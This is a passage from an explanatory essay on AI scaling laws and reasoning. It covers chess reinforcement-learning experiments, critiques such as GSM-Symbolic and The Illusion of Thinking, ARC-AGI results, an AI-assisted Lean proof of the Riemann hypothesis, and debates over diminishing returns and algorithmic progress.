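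The next stage trained the models on written "reasoning" for chess puzzles. Each example laid out several ways the game might continue as a branching search, then gave the solution. The final stage applied reinforcement learning to 36 combinations of pretraining and later training, using four of the model sizes. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of a puzzle's solution.

Models with lower pretraining loss tended to perform better after reinforcement learning. At a given amount of reinforcement learning compute, the ranking of models by pretraining loss almost matched their ranking by puzzle score, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the lowest level of compute and 0.99 at the highest. Loss predicted these scores better than it predicted the scores before reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning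 compute. In this setting, pretraining loss was informative about later problem-solving, as Mayilvahanan's results suggest it can be when models train on the same kind of data.

With a small total budget, pass@1 was highest when nearly all of it went to pretraining, because extra reinforcement learning didn't make up for a weak starting point. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5 to 32 percent in the model with 20 million parameters. For pass@16, reinforcement learning helped the smallest model, but the larger ones barely improved and sometimes got slightly worse, and more pretraining was often the better use of the budget.

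Shen and colleagues also used chess to see which moves reinforcement learning made more likely. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. The models learned to consider more alternatives but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

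A smaller experiment with text gave similar results. Shen and colleagues took 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model, saved after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, and trained each to solve mathematics problems. The checkpoints with more pretraining reached higher scores and improved faster. Only the amount of pretraining varied, so the experiment did not test the effect of model size.

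Reinforcement learning on language models needs pretraining in practice, though not in principle. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than earlier programs by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. Chess has few legal moves in each position and every game ends with a result, so even a random player sometimes wins and can learn from it. A language model with random parameters would almost never write a correct solution, and GRPO provides no training signal on a problem the model never solves. Shen and colleagues started every run from a pretrained model, so they measured how much a better start helps, but not the minimum pretraining that reinforcement learning needs.

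## Reasoning in frontier systems, and forecasts of failure

Outsiders can't run controlled experiments on the pretraining of the largest commercial systems, but they can test which hard problems those systems can solve. In 2024 and 2025, critics published tests that they thought showed language models only imitate reasoning. Later systems have passed some of these tests, and other tests turned out to measure something besides reasoning.

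### School mathematics with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 questions from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K into templates with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 tests of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them. Every version of a question took the same steps to solve, so a model that had learned the method should have scored about the same on every test.

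Google's Gemma2-9B scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best test than on its worst. Changing the numbers in the questions lowered scores more than changing the names did, and adding conditions lowered them further. On the original questions, 21 of the 25 models scored above the middle of their range for the new versions. The team suspected that some models had seen the originals in training.

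The spread alone is weak evidence, because chance would produce a similar one. If a model has an 85 percent chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores typically differ by about 16 points. The drop from the original questions is harder to attribute to chance, but for GPT-4o it was negligible.

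In a more damaging test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added remarks to math problems that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such remarks cut one small model's score by more than 65 percent and also significantly lowered the score of o1-preview, one of the strongest models tested. The team hypothesized that the models of the time were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning".

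That conclusion went further than the results. o1-mini wrongly left the small kiwis out of the count, but the rest of its arithmetic was right, so its mistake was in reading the question. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, and a model trained on thousands of them may learn to use every number it sees. This is a real failure, because the model followed familiar patterns instead of what the question said, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't follow rules.

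### Puzzles with longer solutions

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), also from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that researchers can make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Eight disks take at least 255 moves and ten take 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. The models' accuracy collapsed as the puzzles grew. Giving them the solution procedure made no meaningful difference, which the team took as a sign that the models had trouble carrying out logical steps.

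One reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argued that the models had run out of room to write. It estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks if the model lists its moves once, but only 6 if it repeats the whole list at every step.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found a simpler flaw in the River Crossing test. A boat that holds three people can take at most five pairs across, but the Apple team had also tested larger groups, which cannot all cross. In a repeat of the experiment with solvable cases, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs, but they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks.

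Shojaee and colleagues answered that most models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. They added that a boat for four changes the nature of the problem. The larger boat makes the problem much easier, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until everyone is across. Success with 100 pairs therefore shows that a model can repeat a routine many times, but not that it can plan.

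Models could also collapse on the Tower of Hanoi without lacking the ability to solve it. A model that makes one mistake in every thousand moves would solve the puzzle about 77 percent of the time with eight disks and 36 percent with ten. Telling it the procedure wouldn't help if it already knew the procedure and sometimes made mistakes in carrying it out. The test showed that the models were unreliable on long problems, as Laber and colleagues later measured for addition, but it doesn't establish the paper title's claim that the thinking was an illusion.

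### Puzzles and games with unknown rules

The ARC-AGI tests, started by the AI researcher François Chollet, are meant to measure how well a system copes with something new. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, the organizers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved without training.

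OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, as Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2*. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent on that test and 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions. A player must explore, guess the goal, learn how the game works and plan a way to win. People can solve all of the games, but when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 percent. In the test's standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in this setup, The Decoder reported. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3 percent in November. In an adapted setup that preserves the model's private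 reasoning between moves, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent.

ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of symbols and logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used these to track the game and plan several moves ahead. In one game, its notes listed which mechanisms to extend, retract and shorten, and in what order. This is close to structured reasoning, because Astra had to work out rules for an unfamiliar game and then combine them into a plan.

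Developers may have trained their models on many similar games, which would make the test less new to the models than to the people who tried it. The games are also small and entirely predictable, unlike most of the world, and ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Success on the older puzzles didn't guarantee success on the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6 percent on the games in ARC-AGI-3.

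### Proofs that a computer checks

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's model Claude.

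Lean is a proof assistant, a program that spares mathematicians much of the checking and rechecking that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes. The user writes every definition and step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from what came before. The check doesn't depend on what the words mean, so a step about prime numbers has to pass the same test as a step about made-up things like mivs and dranks.

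Such a proof is more direct evidence of logical competence than a benchmark score. Most benchmarks check only the final answer, which a model can reach through luck, recall or bad reasoning. GPT-5, for example, judged syllogisms correctly but explained some of them wrongly. In Lean, a single invalid step makes the whole proof fail. Claude also could not have recalled the proof from its training text, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

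But a valid proof doesn't show that the model is reliable without a checker. Anthropic staff and Claude later produced a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines. If each line had a 99.9 percent chance of being valid, the chance that every line was valid would be about 1 in 10^33. Claude almost certainly made many mistakes, which it repaired after the checker caught them.

A checker also makes rare successes useful, like those of the base models Yue tested. With Lean, one valid proof among a million failed attempts is enough, provided that someone can afford the compute to generate them all.

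Lean's kernel can reject an invalid step, but it can't identify which of many valid steps will lead to the conclusion. Claude and Alpöge had to do that part of the reasoning. The same choice made proofs hard for Saparov's transformers, because "Alice has fur" was just as valid as the step they needed.

### What people and teams of agents contributed

A computer can confirm a proof of the wrong theorem, so people had to check that the formal statement really was the Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026) raised this point in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of the announcement. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly, and several separately written checkers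 accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files passed and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Alpöge also guided the search. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a timeline in which the work began with a result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October and ended on 16 November. Alpöge was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. From there, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude's contributions included the length of a chain of constructions at the centre of the argument, which Alpöge expected to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

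In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized the claim that scale is enough, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought that current AI could not have achieved it alone. This view gets some support from an earlier attempt, which Anthropic described in August. When asked about the hypothesis, Claude failed to resolve it but found a related result. By November, Claude had Alpöge's guidance and OpenAI's result to build on, and Anthropic may also have improved the model, so it is impossible to tell which of these made the difference.

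Mathematicians can't yet explain the proof in ordinary terms. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it is about 60,000 pages long, and that Alpöge's initial figure of more than 250,000, which Marcus repeated as a criticism, was a joke. The later version needs less than 0.5% as many lines of Lean, so the original's length is a poor measure of how much reasoning the problem required. Rubinstein has drafted a readable 265-page guide with the help of AI, but it relies on thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove.

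Other results of 2026 relied on teams of agents, which are copies of a model that work on parts of a problem and use tools. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) notes that this took 88 hours but built on human research. *Live Science* put the number of agents at about 10,000. In another project, Claude translated the existing 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days with limited human guidance, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026). The translation required an enormous number of valid steps but no new way of proving the theorem.

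### Where the best systems still fail

Success in mathematics may not carry over to other work. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, suggests that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Google researchers looked for failures on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) has 544 such questions, which the team built from ones that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86 percent when they had to answer a question correctly every time, across repeated tries and close variants.

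This applies the idea of GSM-Symbolic to much stronger models and shows that they are still inconsistent. But such a fall doesn't require a special weakness, because a model with a 97 percent chance of being right on each of five independent tries would be right on all five only 86 percent of the time. Errors in visual perception rather than logic accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

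The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When staff graded the models against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

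These are mostly failures of judgement rather than invalid inferences. No program can check whether a report picked out the right findings, so a model gets no signal like the one it gets when Lean rejects a line of a proof. Someone who uses "reasoning" to mean good judgement in open-ended work can fairly say that the best systems still fall short. These systems can clearly reason in the narrower, structured sense, though not perfectly reliably.

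### How the forecasts turned out

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), published in Nautilus eight months before ChatGPT appeared, Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning," citing signs that progress was faltering on measures that included reasoning. Scores on reasoning tests then rose for four years. If the forecast was that deep learning as a whole would stall, it was wrong. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was only about scaling. The rise doesn't refute that narrower forecast, because developers changed much more than scale. The words "may already" also make the forecast hard to score, a complaint Rushing and Gomez-Lavin made about believers in scale.

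The essay's best example now supports its argument less well. In 2021, a program built on symbols had beaten the best neural networks by three to one at NetHack, a game that creates a new dungeon each time. Marcus explained that players have to understand such a game because they can't memorize it, and that neural networks often do badly on anything new. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are simpler than NetHack, but they also require understanding rather than memory, and a neural network now wins nearly all of them.

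Marcus was more accurate in predicting that AI would "very likely" need to revisit the idea of manipulating symbols. Lean manipulates symbols, and the year's most famous proofs depended on it. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote its own search programs and planners for the games. But Marcus also expected deep learning to be "only a tiny part of what we need to build", and it played a large part in both the proofs and Astra's programs.

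ARC Prize, Chollet's organization, made a more precise forecast and reported that it had failed. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected that the number of actions a player needs would "remain a dividing line between humans and AI". It had tested about 500 members of the public and used their median number of actions as the baseline. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

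In his essay, Marcus also quoted two prominent believers, the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman. The table also includes some forecasts about mathematics that Williams and Mowshowitz collected.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | On reading medical scans, it was "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better" than radiologists | In 2022, Marcus counted "not a single radiologist" replaced |
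| Hinton, 2020 | "deep learning is going to be able to do everything" | Has no deadline, so it can't fail |
| Altman, 2021 | Within a few years, "computers that can think" would "read legal documents" and "give medical advice" | Chatbots now do the last two, with mistakes; the first depends on the meaning of "think" |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 10 percent chance that another Millennium Prize problem would fall by the end of the year | The Riemann hypothesis fell in November |
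| Terence Tao, mathematician, 2026 | An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050 | It came 24 years earlier |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site, November 2026 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 | It came within days |

Hinton was too optimistic about radiology, though replacing radiologists is a harder test than reading scans better than they do. If an event given a 10 percent chance happens, that alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but all three forecasts about mathematics erred in the same direction. Branwen's 2022 suggestion about automated theorem proving looks better.

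### Why these successes don't show that scale is enough

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both setups at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

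The same model scored from 17.5 to 99.9 percent across twelve runs with identical pretraining, so scale explains none of that range. The adapted setup probably revealed an ability the model already had. OpenAI had found the same with GPT-5.6 Sol, which struggled to learn over time in the standard setup because it lost its earlier reasoning and the oldest part of its history. Even so, a high score on the adapted setup reflects both the model and its memory.

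The ability also has several sources. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without separating their effects. The proofs also involved factors other than scale, including tools, many attempts and, for the Riemann hypothesis, an expert's guidance.

Developers also withhold details that would help to separate these causes. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that nobody outside the company knew the system's architecture, its training or how often it had failed. Marcus wrote that the system might be a step towards general intelligence or only "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data". The failure rate matters because even a long list of valid proofs doesn't show whether a system solves one problem in two or one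 in ten thousand.

Even so, the claim that language models cannot reason is wrong, because a single clear success refutes it. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, and it had no proof checker or way to run code in either setup in the table. Any logic that Lean supplied in the proofs therefore does not explain this success. Showing that scale alone is enough would require a comparison in which only scale varies, and no 2026 result from a frontier system provides one.

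The closest thing to such a comparison would be to test pretrained models of several sizes before any reinforcement learning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* separates models that answer without extended reasoning from those that use it. But its examples of the first kind, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, date from early 2025, and their developers had trained both further after pretraining.

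## What further scaling would buy, and what drove past gains

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a test of pretraining scale in a frontier model. It answers without extended reasoning, and the philosopher Toby Ord says in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that training it took about ten times the usual compute. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists GPT-4.5's pretraining loss on a held-out sample of code and its score on Anthropic's index of general capability.

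| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5's loss was about 3 percent lower than GPT-4o's, roughly what the Chinchilla formula predicts for ten times the compute, although Hoffmann and colleagues fitted that formula to different text. GPT-4.5 was also clearly more capable than GPT-4o, but o3 improved on GPT-4o by more than twice as much, with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

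People who say that scaling is failing can mean at least three different things, which need different evidence.

- **The loss curve bends.** More compute lowers the reducible loss by less than the power law predicts. To show this, a developer would have to plot reducible loss against compute for models trained in the same way on the same kind of text.
- **The loss keeps falling, but task scores stop rising.** The evidence would be a series of models with lower and lower loss and flat scores, on tests that still leave room for improvement.
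- **Scores rise too slowly to justify the cost.** This takes figures for what each improvement costs and what it is worth to the people who use it. A scaling law contains neither.

### What the companies' loss figures show

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from OpenAI's own codebase, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

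*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2's pretraining loss was barely better than GPT-4's after almost three years, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

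These figures are good evidence against a plateau, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) concludes. They can't show whether the curve has bent, because OpenAI plotted loss against date instead of compute, which Raschka also regrets. OpenAI may have spent little more on pretraining during the slow years. The gains in the fast months may come as much from better methods, or from more code in the training text, as from scale. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test sample is small. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

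Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) with a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but warned that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage notes that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index.

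### Whether task scores stop rising

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that bigger models are no longer reliably better. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a summary of the paper, gives two of her examples: Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) outperforms Falcon (180 billion), and Aya 23 (8 billion) outperforms BLOOM (176 billion). Hooker found the same trend across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

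These comparisons show that parameter count is a poor guide to ability, but parameters are only one part of scale. Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size that used the same training compute, because Chinchilla was trained on more text. To show that scaling itself has stopped working, Hooker would need pairs of models that differ in compute but not in methods or the quality of their training text.

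Hooker also points out that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, which fits Lourie's finding that just 39 percent of tasks followed a simple curve. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and predicted scores directly from the training budget, without predicting the loss first. A simple power law then described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, and it extrapolated better than the earlier approach. The forecasting method may therefore have caused some of the irregularity in earlier forecasts. Neither result supports the claim that scores stop rising while the loss still falls, and GPT-4.5 is a small piece of evidence against it.

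### Diminishing returns

The claim that improvement takes too much compute has better support. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), Ord argues that the scaling laws demonstrate "poor but predictable scaling". GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the model before, and Ord remarks that people in any other field would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss and calculates from Kaplan's exponent that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it requires grows much faster than the third power.

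But the 20th power depends on that definition. According to the corrected fit, even a perfect predictor would have a loss of about 1.82 nats on Chinchilla's text, so on Ord's measure it would be less than 10 percent more accurate than Chinchilla. This minimum loss would also produce the bend in the Chinchilla curve, which Ord treats as a sign of even worse scaling. Measured by reducible loss, the loss above this minimum, returns still diminish, but far less steeply.

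CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, projected similarly diminishing returns to spending. Raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the share of programs it wrote correctly from about 65 to 75 percent, but a billion dollars would bring that to only about 80 percent, and a trillion to 90. The best actual results had already passed these figures because people had found better ways to use existing models.

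One reply to Ord is that a small reduction in errors can matter a lot on long tasks, where errors compound. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 200 steps without a mistake 13 percent of the time. If its error rate falls in line with reducible loss, ten times the compute removes about a third of its errors and raises its success rate to about 25 percent. It can then handle tasks 40 to 50 percent longer with the same reliability. Returns still diminish, because the next improvement of the same size takes another tenfold increase in compute. But errors may fall faster than this assumes, since Laber's distilled models handled sums almost five times as long with ten times the parameters.

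Spending ten times as much to handle tasks 50 percent longer looks like a bad bargain if a task's value is proportional to its length. But a developer pays for training once and can sell the result to millions of people. Ord grants that financial returns may grow much faster than technical measures of quality, and that this could justify very high costs.

OpenAI has published figures in which its compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. This doesn't show that the added compute caused the revenue growth. Ord thinks it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute the company could afford, and doubts that ten times the compute in one year would have brought ten times the revenue.

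### Cheaper compute and better methods

Diminishing returns matter less if the price of each step keeps falling. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, separates logical compute, the amount of work that a standard version of the model would require, from the energy that it takes to do that work. Logical compute enters the scaling law, while better chips, lower-precision arithmetic and more efficient designs reduce the energy. If efficiency doubles b times a year and the annual energy budget stays the same, then after t years the reducible loss, as a share of its starting value, is

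X(t) = [1 + (2^(bt) − 1) / (b ln 2)]^(−k)

The expression in square brackets is the total logical compute so far, in units of the first budget, and k is the compute exponent. Lu's illustration uses 0.063 for k, which is low compared with the exponents from the Chinchilla fits. The table gives results after five years for Lu's value and the corrected Chinchilla exponent.

| Efficiency gain each year | Total compute, relative to the start | Reducible loss removed (k = 0.063) | Reducible loss removed (k = 0.178) |
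|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 times | 11% | 27% |
| Half a doubling, as in Moore's law | 14 times | 15% | 38% |
| Sixfold | 4,300 times | 41% | 77% |

Ord objects that a year of algorithmic progress only reduces the compute needed by a constant factor, so if improvement required exponentially more compute before, it still does afterwards. That is true of one year's progress, but repeating the same reduction every year has the same effect as increasing the compute budget by that factor every year. Ord and Lu therefore mostly disagree about how long the efficiency gains will last.

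Lu's argument explains how progress can continue despite a small exponent, but it supports scale alone less than its title suggests. On this account, the law stays useful because engineers keep finding better methods. Counting their gains as extra logical compute makes the law harder to refute, since an unexpectedly good model can always count as evidence of greater efficiency.

### The supply of text

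Pretraining needs text as well as compute. Under Chinchilla's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, and one ten times larger needs 58 trillion. By the corrected formula, if developers had no more text than Chinchilla was trained on, even an infinitely large model could remove only about half of Chinchilla's reducible loss, because the other half comes from the limited data.

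Ord expects high-quality text to run short, which would reduce the share of compute that goes to pretraining. In February 2026 he predicted that scaling's contribution to AI progress would roughly halve, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027. He was neutral on whether the scaling laws themselves would hold. OpenAI's loss began to fall rapidly that same month, but this doesn't contradict his forecast, because the fall may not have come from more compute.

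Training repeatedly on the same text partly substitutes for new text. But in Wang's experiments, larger models trained too long on a fixed set of facts got worse at inferring unseen ones.

Better text can also make up for a shortage. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss. With a budget of 10^19 operations, the newest text matched the results of the oldest with a twelfth of the compute. The newest recipes, which included changes to architecture and training settings, reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 3.7. So the quantity of text is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from it, and improvements in its quality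 don't count as scale alone.

### Dividing the credit

Several researchers have tried to divide past progress between compute and better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model to put AI systems and benchmarks on a single scale, which allows comparisons between systems that share no benchmarks. The paper combines the resulting trend with data on training compute and finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year, according to Epoch AI's summary.

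An earlier estimate, based on data from 2012 to 2023, put algorithmic progress at threefold per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It compared models from 2023 to 2025, included gains from post-training, and measured how quickly later developers could match an existing model with less compute. This method gives a high figure if the first model to reach a level used compute inefficiently. A later model can also learn from an earlier one's outputs, and so benefit from another developer's compute.

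Ord cites an estimate that training compute has grown fourfold a year. The table combines that rate with each estimate of algorithmic progress and divides the total growth between the two on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the estimate | Compute saved by better methods each year | Share of progress from better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate | 3 times | 44% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 56% |
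| MIRI, low end | 16 times | 67% |
| MIRI, high end | 60 times | 75% |

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, counting reinforcement learning. A commenter there notes that the largest models may have exceeded that number.

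By Ord's numbers, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so most of these Claude models used less than five times as much. With methods unchanged, five times the compute would remove only about a quarter of the reducible loss. That seems far too little to explain the difference between GPT-4 and the models of 2026, so scale alone probably did not produce most of the improvement in reasoning over those years.

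The timing of progress also suggests a large role for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* traces this acceleration to OpenAI alone. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests this is because Anthropic began training reasoning models on a large scale later.

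### Methods that need scale

None of these divisions is clean, because some methods save little compute in small models and a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. In its example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25.

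A developer who moves from the old design at the smaller scale to the new design at the larger one gains the equivalent of 400,000 times the compute. If they scale up first, compute contributes a factor of 100,000 and the new design a factor of 4. If they adopt the new design first, it contributes a factor of only 1.1 and compute contributes about 364,000. The final model is the same either way, so nothing about it determines how much of the gain to attribute to the design.

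The choice of calculation also matters for estimates of yearly progress. In another of Davidson's examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, the 2026 methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. The company could instead use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the 2026 methods are only 2.5 times as efficient by this measure. Davidson guesses that companies use the first calculation, which includes some of the benefit of the larger budget, but that the difference over a single year is small.

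Over longer periods it could be large. If Patel and Han's two factors multiply, better text and better recipes together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44 in six years. That is less than twofold a year, compared with an estimated sixfold a year for frontier models. Their largest training runs used about a two-millionth of GPT-4's compute, so they would have missed most of the benefit of any method that needs scale. Their experiments also left out reinforcement learning and unpublished methods, which could explain part of the gap.

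The transformer is probably the most important example. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, drawing on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, reports that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows as models get larger. Companies would have gained less from their compute if they had scaled up LSTMs instead, and little from switching to transformers if they had kept their models small.

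## Whether built-in structure reasons better than scale

Several prominent researchers think AI needs another design change as important as the transformer before it can reason as people do, and some have left large companies to work on one. They disagree about what current models lack.

### What the critics would build instead

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a system that has to predict every word, as language models do, or every pixel wastes effort on details that don't matter, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, which can leave out such details. He aims to build a world model, an internal simulation that lets a system try out an action before taking it. The news site Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These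 researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had never seen before.

David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research until 2026, objects to learning from human data. He expects superhuman intelligence to come from systems that learn by trial and error without imitating people, as AlphaZero did in chess. His new company has raised over a billion dollars but has no product yet.

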